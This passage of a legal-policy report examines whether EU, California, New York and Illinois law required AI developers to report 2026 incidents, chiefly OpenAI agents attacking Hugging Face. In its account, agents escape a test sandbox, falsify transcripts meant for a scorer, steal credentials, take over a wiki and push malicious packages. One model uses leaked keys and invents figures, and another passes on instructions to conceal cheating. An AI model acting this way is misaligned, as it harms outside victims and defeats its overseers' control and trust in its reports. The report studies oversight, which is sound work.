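But Section 1 includes Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Under the amended Article 113, Article 6 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed uses, such as ranking emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until the relevant date, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on, and a regulator would struggle to fine it for not reporting. When lawmakers agreed on the delay, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident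 reporting among the postponed duties. That is right in practice, although the date Article 73 takes effect did not change.

Many systems will have even longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system with a listed use that is on the market before December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are never modified. A public ambulance service that buys its software in 2027 and never changes it might therefore use it for nearly three years before the requirements apply.

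The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with the same deadlines. The AI Office must then promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Exceptions include systems that police and border authorities provide. This arrangement makes sense for AI agents, because the office that supervises a model would also hear about failures of the products that the model's developer builds on it.

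Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 on what companies have to report. The Commission published a draft on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and accepted comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has finished it.

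*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one incident through one event, a weakness that matters for AI agents. Its example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the operators broke their attack into tasks that each looked innocent, so no single task would clearly have been reportable. The draft also gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no way to report an incident. This second gap may be the more serious one for the incidents of 2026, since outsiders discovered several of them.

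### The deadlines for general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, so it was in force during the incidents of 2026.

The Act does not set a number of days for "without undue delay", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Companies can use this voluntary code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed all of it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the code's deadlines, which mostly match those of Article 73.

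| Type of harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

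The first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The company must also describe its response and recommend what the authorities should do. If it does not yet know something, it has to say so. It then updates the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that led the model to act as it did and any safeguards that failed, and related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. An investigator trying to find out why an agent broke into a hospital would want this information, but no deadline applies to it until the company considers the incident resolved.

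The company must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. But this requirement in the Code applies only to what the company has documented, and developers may delete ordinary prompts before anyone recognises an incident. The Commission therefore expects providers to track relevant information continuously, before they know of any incident.

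A company that has not signed the Code has no deadline in days. The Act requires only that it report without undue delay. A signatory that missed the Code's five-day deadline would not automatically break the law, but it would find it harder to argue that it had reported without undue delay, because it had agreed to that deadline.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, but it is less certain whether the law required it to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026), published by the legal research institute LawAI, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that it did, but only if the authorities interpret the Act according to its purpose.

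Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving models, but the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems. The Act distinguishes a model, essentially a set of trained weights, from an AI system, a working product built around a model. Lawmakers first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose. They added the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but did not adapt the definition.

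An incident is serious if it leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The attack injured nobody. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and the public record shows no infringement of fundamental rights serious enough to count. The remaining ground is harm to property, which Bastians and Herbosch think means harm to physical objects, at least where the Act deals with systems. The agents took credentials and private code but damaged nothing physical, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

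The Commission reads "serious incident" more broadly. Its guidelines on general-purpose models include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure." The Code of Practice likewise requires a report if a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to such a breach. Courts do not have to follow either document. But the Commission is the only body that enforces these rules, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignores them risks enforcement action.

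Bastians and Herbosch argue that a breach "related to the model" includes attacks by the model, although the phrase could be read to cover only attacks on it, such as the theft of its weights. They point out that one of the Commission's examples is "(self-)exfiltration", which includes a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code also lists cyberattacks by a model among the risks that developers must address, so it would be strange if developers did not have to report one.

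Neither document explains what makes a breach "serious". Bastians and Herbosch count the agents' escape from the test environment, the number of agents and the falsified transcripts among the signs that this one was. All of these concern how far OpenAI lost control rather than how much damage Hugging Face suffered. They are good reasons to want a report, but another developer could reasonably judge seriousness by the damage.

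### The unreleased model

The Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

That conclusion is weaker because the remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the break-in. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, notes that the model was available in Europe and that OpenAI therefore had to report serious incidents.

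The duty to report applies even when a model contributed to an incident only indirectly, under both the Act and the Code. Bastians and Herbosch argue that once GPT-5.6 Sol had brought the attack within the Act, OpenAI also had to include the internal model in its report. Otherwise the report would have left out the model that did most of the damage.

So whether the law required a report may have depended on a model that ran about one in twenty of the agents. If OpenAI had run the same test only on the internal model, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, but OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it had no duty to report.

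The exemption for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic were doing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty.

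Lagodinsky is right that developers need to know in advance. Under the broad exemption, a company that deliberately tested an agent on the live internet could have duties under the Act, while one that lost control of a contained test would have none. That result is also odd, because regulators most need to hear about the second case.

Because OpenAI chose to report, nobody had to settle these questions. The date of its formal report is not publicly known. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. If that is accurate, OpenAI gave some notice by 21 July, a day after linking its agents to the attack. The Code's five-day deadline, counted from that link, would have fallen on 25 July. OpenAI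 could easily have met it, but the early notice may not have been the formal report.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

OpenAI did not file a report about an incident at the code library RubyGems. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI's agents flooded the library in May with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Outside researchers disclosed the incident on 11 September. A week later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

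OpenAI says that its agents used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, it probably had nothing to report. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted a cyberattack. The Commission's guidelines do not clearly cover near misses, so it is unclear whether an attempt can be a serious breach when nobody is known to have lost anything.

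If the episode counted as a serious breach and OpenAI first learned of it from the researchers on 11 September, the Code's five-day reporting period would have ended on 16 September, two days before Euractiv wrote that the Commission had no report.

News reports disagree on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, answering questions about the wiki, said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, the Swiss finance site cash.ch and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* all took this to be a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

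Regnier's quoted words do not name the incident that the report concerned, so he might have been referring to OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, which the Commission already had. The context makes a report about the wiki more likely, and three outlets interpreted his words that way, but the Commission would have to confirm it.

Regnier also refused to say when the report had arrived. The activity on the wiki ran from 11 May to 2 July, so a report in early September would have come about two months after it ended. Whether that was undue delay depends on when people at OpenAI recognised what the agents were doing, which the company has not said.

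It is also unclear which deadline would have applied. TNW notes that nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, and that the Code sets no obvious deadline for a model that merely behaves in unintended ways. But according to Swissinfo, some of the agents tried to exploit security flaws in the wiki. OpenAI could have treated those attempts as a cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline, or as a less urgent kind of harm, which has a 15-day deadline, or it could have reported them voluntarily.

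OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian government websites. Euractiv suggests the company may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since its only undisputed report concerned its most serious known incident. That is plausible, but late discovery or the company's habit of classifying some incidents as misalignment could also explain the missing reports.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

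The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and does so through the AI Office. The office can ask the developer for information beyond the incident report. It can also evaluate the model. If the developer has kept the model in a usable form, this would let the office test whether it repeats the behaviour that caused an incident.

The AI Office can ask a developer to reduce a risk. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose, which seems overstated. His point about enforcement is more convincing, because a model that is already online may remain available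 whatever its developer agrees to do.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. According to TNW, the Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules. That gives a developer a reason to answer follow-up questions fully even if it doubts that it had to report the incident.

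The attack on Hugging Face, the RubyGems episode and the activity on the wiki all took place before August. Developers already had a duty to report then, but the Commission could not fine them for breaking it until 2 August. A developer could argue that it should not be fined for failing to report before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer knew about an incident and still had not reported it after 2 August.

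The Omnibus gave the AI Office more powers over AI systems that developers build on their own models. According to Orrick, these include remote and on-site inspections, and the AI Office can recover its costs when it finds a violation. National authorities that suspect a violation can ask the AI Office to act, but it has up to four months to tell them whether it will. Inspectors could learn which staff saw an alert and what they did about it, which OpenAI kept out of METR and Redwood's investigation. However, these powers concern systems on the market and may not extend to a research model that a company uses only internally.

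So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, its first regulatory step under the new powers. It is working on the hacking incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and is discussing with OpenAI and other developers their plans to change how they control models. Regnier warned companies that an incident report is "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures they intend to take. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not evaluated a model or fined anyone because of these incidents.

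Bastians and Herbosch note that Article 78(5) also allows EU regulators, including the AI Office, to share information from these reports with their American counterparts. US federal or California officials might therefore learn about an American company's incident from EU regulators, even if no American law required the company to report it.

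## When must an AI developer report under California's SB 53 and similar state laws?

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. These duties took effect on 1 January 2026, so they applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Cal OES nevertheless thought OpenAI had nothing to report, and most parts of the law's definition of an incident do require a death, an injury or enormous damage. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition.

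### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report applies to any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. The duty applies whether or not the company has released the model, so the doubts about unreleased models under the EU AI Act do not arise in California. The research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack would count if its training exceeded that threshold.

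The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| What happened | Harm that must have resulted |
|---|---|
| Somebody accessed, changed or took a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk became reality | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer lost control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
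| A frontier model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on the scale in the second row, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

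These thresholds leave some large gaps. If a thief copied all the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have to report it only if somebody was hurt as a result. If an agent escaped and did $900 million of damage to a bank without injuring anyone, the loss would be too small for the second category. The third category would not apply either, because it requires an injury, though a broken arm caused by the loss of control would be enough. The escape would have to be reported only if the agent had also deceived the developer.

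In the hospital example, suppose the agent's commands shut down the booking system and the resulting delay injured a patient. The agent's developer might have to report this as a loss of control, even if another company was running the agent. But the law does not define "loss of control", and the developer could argue that an agent it could still switch off was under control. The developer might also not know about the injury.

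The fourth category excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a closed-off system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. If it used deception to escape, the exclusion would probably apply, since the researcher had asked it to escape. The internet access is harder to classify because nobody had asked for it.

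### The two deadlines

The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but the law does not define discovery. A developer could count from the day it noticed the event or from the day it realised that the event met the definition. Those dates may be close together for an injury, but they could be weeks apart for the fourth category, because the developer has to judge whether its model's deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

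OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. If that had been a critical safety incident, the report would have been due on 20 July. If the reporting period had instead started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public.

The developer must send the 24-hour notice to whichever authority suits the incident, such as a police force or a public safety agency, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear. Read literally, this duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of incident require that harm has already occurred. If an agent took control of the hospital's drug pumps but had not yet hurt a patient, its developer would have no duty to give notice within 24 hours unless the agent had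 also deceived the developer.

A court might interpret the duty more broadly, because the California Legislature directed that the law be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and one of the purposes it listed is to inform public authorities promptly of emerging risks. A responsible company would call the hospital and the police without waiting for a lawyer's opinion. But the law should cover the drug pumps expressly, because a reporting law is mainly for companies that would not call.

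### What a report contains and who sees it

A report to Cal OES has to include four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a frontier model

A developer could fit the required report on one page. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have written that between 11 and 13 July, during an internal test, its agents deceived the company's monitoring and broke into another company's systems. The law does not expressly require the developer to name the victim or the model, hand over transcripts or explain the cause.

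Arnold and Llerena list questions that a report this short would leave open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether earlier incidents should have warned the company, and whether any harm is continuing. A developer that learns the answers later may amend its report but does not have to. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires a developer to send updates every four weeks and finally explain the root cause.

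Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident. They cannot obtain incident reports through a public records request, because legislators were concerned that publication could endanger public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Legislators may receive a redacted version, according to CalMatters (2025).

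The list of recipients does not include victims or foreign governments. If OpenAI had reported the attack before contacting Hugging Face, SB 53 would not have required Cal OES to tell Hugging Face whose agents had broken in.

### What Cal OES can do with a report

Cal OES must review every incident report that a frontier developer submits, and may review those from the public. SB 53 gives it no power to order a technical investigation, obtain the agents' transcripts, question the developer's staff or require a follow-up report. It can ask for more information, but the developer can decline. An investigation would therefore depend on another office. For example, Cal OES could forward the report to the FBI, which can seek a warrant if it suspects a crime.

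Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They could give Cal OES some warning about an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

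How useful the summaries are depends on how thorough the assessments are. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to make fewer assessments, or to look less closely, if it only has to report the ones it makes and the law sets no minimum standard for them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use, but the developer largely decides what the framework requires.

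From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report annually to the Legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. It must anonymise and aggregate the information, which will be difficult if there are only one or two incidents, because outsiders could easily guess which companies were involved.

Cal OES has a working portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially, linked from its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. It is unclear whether any developer has used it to report an incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

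If Cal OES received no reports, companies might still be complying with the law, because the threshold is so high that they might have had nothing to report. The annual report should at least show how many incidents Cal OES has reviewed, but it will not include the number of events that companies considered and decided not to report, which would be more informative.

### The penalty for not reporting

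A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies it applies to. OpenAI has been spending more than half a million dollars a day to search its old logs, so the penalty would cover less than two days of that work. By comparison, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A California lawsuit would still bring publicity and could force a company to produce internal documents, and the company may worry about those effects more than the penalty.

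The same penalty applies if a large developer does not follow its own safety framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company could therefore be penalized over an attack it did not have to report, if the attorney general showed that its staff had ignored its published procedures. For the Hugging Face attack, the alarms of June and July would then matter more than whether the attack met the definition of an incident.

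Developers may eventually be able to meet SB 53's reporting requirements by following federal rules. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chose to follow the designated document would not have to meet the state's own requirements, but would break state law if it failed to meet the federal ones. This could make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that opted for it. The practices that three federal agencies published in October would qualify only if Cal OES found them strict enough.

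### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

Arnold and Llerena checked the attack against the four categories in July and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. The first and third categories do not apply because nobody was killed or injured. The second requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 counts intangible property, so the loss of private code and credentials could be relevant, whereas it would not count as harm to property on a literal reading of the EU AI Act. But nothing on the public record suggests a loss close to $1 billion, and SB 53 disregards any fall in the value of a company's shares.

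That leaves the fourth category, deception. It applies only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July it was not public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The evidence that they had tried to hide it became stronger in late August, when the METR and Redwood investigators reported that agents had falsified at least 96 of their transcripts, which the agents expected an automated scorer to read. OpenAI could reply that these were small experiments and that no such scorer existed, so the agents had not subverted any monitoring. That argument is weaker for the agents' escape onto the internet,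 which defeated one of OpenAI's controls, although an escape is not necessarily a deception.

The exclusion for evaluations probably would not have helped OpenAI. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test the company was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the behavior in question. OpenAI had not designed its hacking test to find out whether the models would deceive the company or attack a stranger.

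The hardest question is whether the attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena accept that an agent's ability to hack on its own increases the damage it can do, but point out that most improvements in AI models do the same. An attack that hurt nobody and cost little money is far less severe than one that kills or injures more than 50 people.

One could reasonably argue the opposite, because OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded the developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. A similar attack on a hospital network could plausibly kill people.

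Much depends on the baseline for measuring the increase in risk, which the law does not specify. If the baseline is what the developer believed before the attack, the risk had clearly increased, because OpenAI had thought its test environment would contain the agents. If it is the risk the model already posed, the attack may only have revealed a danger that had existed since training. The first reading fits a reporting law better, because the state needs to know when a developer learns that its assumptions were wrong.

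California's officials disagreed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026 that Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is correct in general, but it does not explain why this attack fell below the threshold.

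Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full reports, so the evidence of falsified transcripts was not yet public. It is unclear whether Cal OES has reconsidered since. Its opinion matters because it runs the reporting system, but the attorney general enforces the law and a court would have the final say.

Breakouts disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to a Politico report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED describes another case at OpenAI, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. All three companies chose to disclose these incidents publicly.

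State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, does not appear to have argued that it covered the Hugging Face attack. He told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but does not consider the work finished.

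### Why the threshold is so high

Legislators wanted a law that would alert the state to serious dangers from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. In a July 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor. Legislators meant the bill to carry out recommendations from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which experts prepared at the governor's request. A high threshold also spares Cal OES from reviewing reports of all unusual model behavior in testing.

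Politics also shaped the bill, because after the veto Wiener needed one that Newsom would sign. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. According to the committee's September 2025 analysis, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those involving actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At least one change broadened the law. The July draft had defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, while the final law counts deaths or serious injuries of more than 50 people.

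SB 53's section on whistleblowers still defines "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly. Under that definition, the theft of a model's weights counts if it leads to property damage, even if nobody is hurt. The definition determines which employees the section protects, but does not affect what their employer must report.

Arnold and Llerena object that a government would learn of a disaster that killed dozens of people even without a report from the developer. They also think the fourth category puts the steps in the wrong order. It takes an investigation to work out whether a model deceived its developer and what that implies about future risk, but the developer must reach those conclusions before it owes the state a report that might prompt an investigation. The developer also has an interest in concluding that the risk has not increased.

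A large AI company can write down a date and a short description with almost no effort, which weakens the concern about burdening companies. The state could therefore ask for such reports about many more events and keep the high threshold for more demanding disclosures. Cal OES would need enough staff to read them. It has at least hired Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute.

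*Trust but Verify* says SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. By that measure, the reporting threshold has worked badly. The attack on Hugging Face provided more evidence about autonomous agents than almost any earlier event, yet under Cal OES's reading of the law, the state was not entitled to any report on it. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In November, a panel he had convened recommended broader reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

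### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the California and New York laws. Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same doubts in each state.

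A developer cannot assume that California's 15-day deadline applies elsewhere. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a limit of 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If a developer both discovered an incident and determined that it qualified on 1 March 2027, it would have to report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. But the developer may have more control over when New York's clock starts. If it took three weeks to determine that the incident qualified, the New York report would not be due until 25 March, by which time the California deadline might have passed.

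The states also differ in what officials can do with the information. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting the sharing of companies' assessments of the risks from internal use, and give the example of a report kept inside an Illinois agency. Those assessments may contain the earliest signs of a danger to national security, which a state agency is poorly equipped to handle alone.

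The use of the same definition in three laws could still help settle what it means. Cal OES's opinion on the Hugging Face attack does not bind officials in New York or Illinois. If either state decided that an autonomous attack on another company does demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, developers would have to report such attacks there and would find it harder to justify not reporting them in California.

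## What happens when no law requires a report, or the victim is in another country?

If no law requires a report, the developer decides whom to tell and when. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to Australia's parliament in October and said they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*. A reporting law may not help a victim abroad, because SB 53 requires reports to authorities in California, and the EU AI Act to authorities in Europe.

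Several voluntary arrangements partly fill the gap, but none is known to set a fixed deadline for telling a victim or its government.

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Time limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's misalignment framework | OpenAI tells the public | Target of 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | Voluntary; published in September |
| OpenAI's notices to victims | OpenAI tells the affected organisation | "Immediately", once OpenAI is confident | Voluntary |
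| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies tell one another | None known | Voluntary; signed in March 2025 |
| White House accord | No known duty to report incidents | None known | Voluntary; signed in September |
| Anthropic's memorandum with Singapore | Anthropic and the government exchange technical information | None known | Signed in October |
| Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act | EU authorities may tell regulators abroad | None | In force; no known use for these incidents |
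| US–China incident channel | The two governments tell each other | None known | Announced in September |

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI wrote its framework after outside researchers exposed its agents' activity on the German wiki. The researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

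OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out on 16 September, together with reports on six cases. Any employee can flag a possible incident. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

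- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI can report the case with little further investigation and aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** The case needs more technical review, and OpenAI aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Large investigation:** The case is complex and may require OpenAI to notify third parties. There is no fixed timetable.

OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the large investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework sets no time limit for that track, even though such attacks are the kind of incident that outsiders most need to hear about. Publishing details of a security flaw that the victim has not fixed could help other attackers, so there is reason to be careful. A private notice to the victim carries much less of that risk, and OpenAI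 could set a deadline for it even if it sets none for publication.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that a published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and how it plans to respond. In one of the six cases, a user asked a model for a company's earnings figures. The model searched for exposed access keys, used them without authorisation, and made up the figures when it still could not get them. An incident like this would probably fall below every legal reporting threshold, because it caused no known injury or serious damage.

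Another case came closer to SB 53's category for deception. During training, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. OpenAI itself would have judged whether this met the law's test of increased catastrophic risk.

The earliest of the six cases dated from October 2025, eleven months before the public heard about it. OpenAI cautioned that the reports were not a full list and did not measure how often such behaviour occurs. In September it was working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. LawAI warns that internal or competitive considerations could make a company less open later, and nobody could hold OpenAI to the framework if that happened.

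### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have published equivalents with time limits. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced AI, found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. It did find that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its "ASL-2" safety standard. That notice would be about the model's capabilities, so Anthropic could keep the promise without ever reporting an incident.

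Anthropic has since published a detailed report on its own breakouts. Google was less forthcoming about Gemini's intrusions into three companies during an outside laboratory's tests of the model. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, after nearly two months (presumably counted from when Google learned of the intrusions). Meta also disclosed an incident months after it happened.

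### What developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of knowledge that may prevent future harm. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it.

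After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office and shut down the models as part of its response. It could also have told Google how its agents had escaped. The brief does not discuss how soon a developer should tell the victim.

The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking or acting autonomously. They may use what they receive only for safety and security. The agreement could help a developer fix its test environment after a competitor's agents escaped from a similar one. Only member companies take part so far, so a hospital or a government would learn nothing from it, though the Forum wants to explore sharing with governments. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements but doesn't describe any.

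The Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than mandatory reporting. Like CIRCIA's critics, it worries that officials would receive too many unimportant reports, and that companies would share less with one another if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. It also objects to deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause. These concerns are reasonable, although the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. Under its approach, OpenAI might have discussed the alarms of June and early July with its competitors without telling any government.

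### The White House accord

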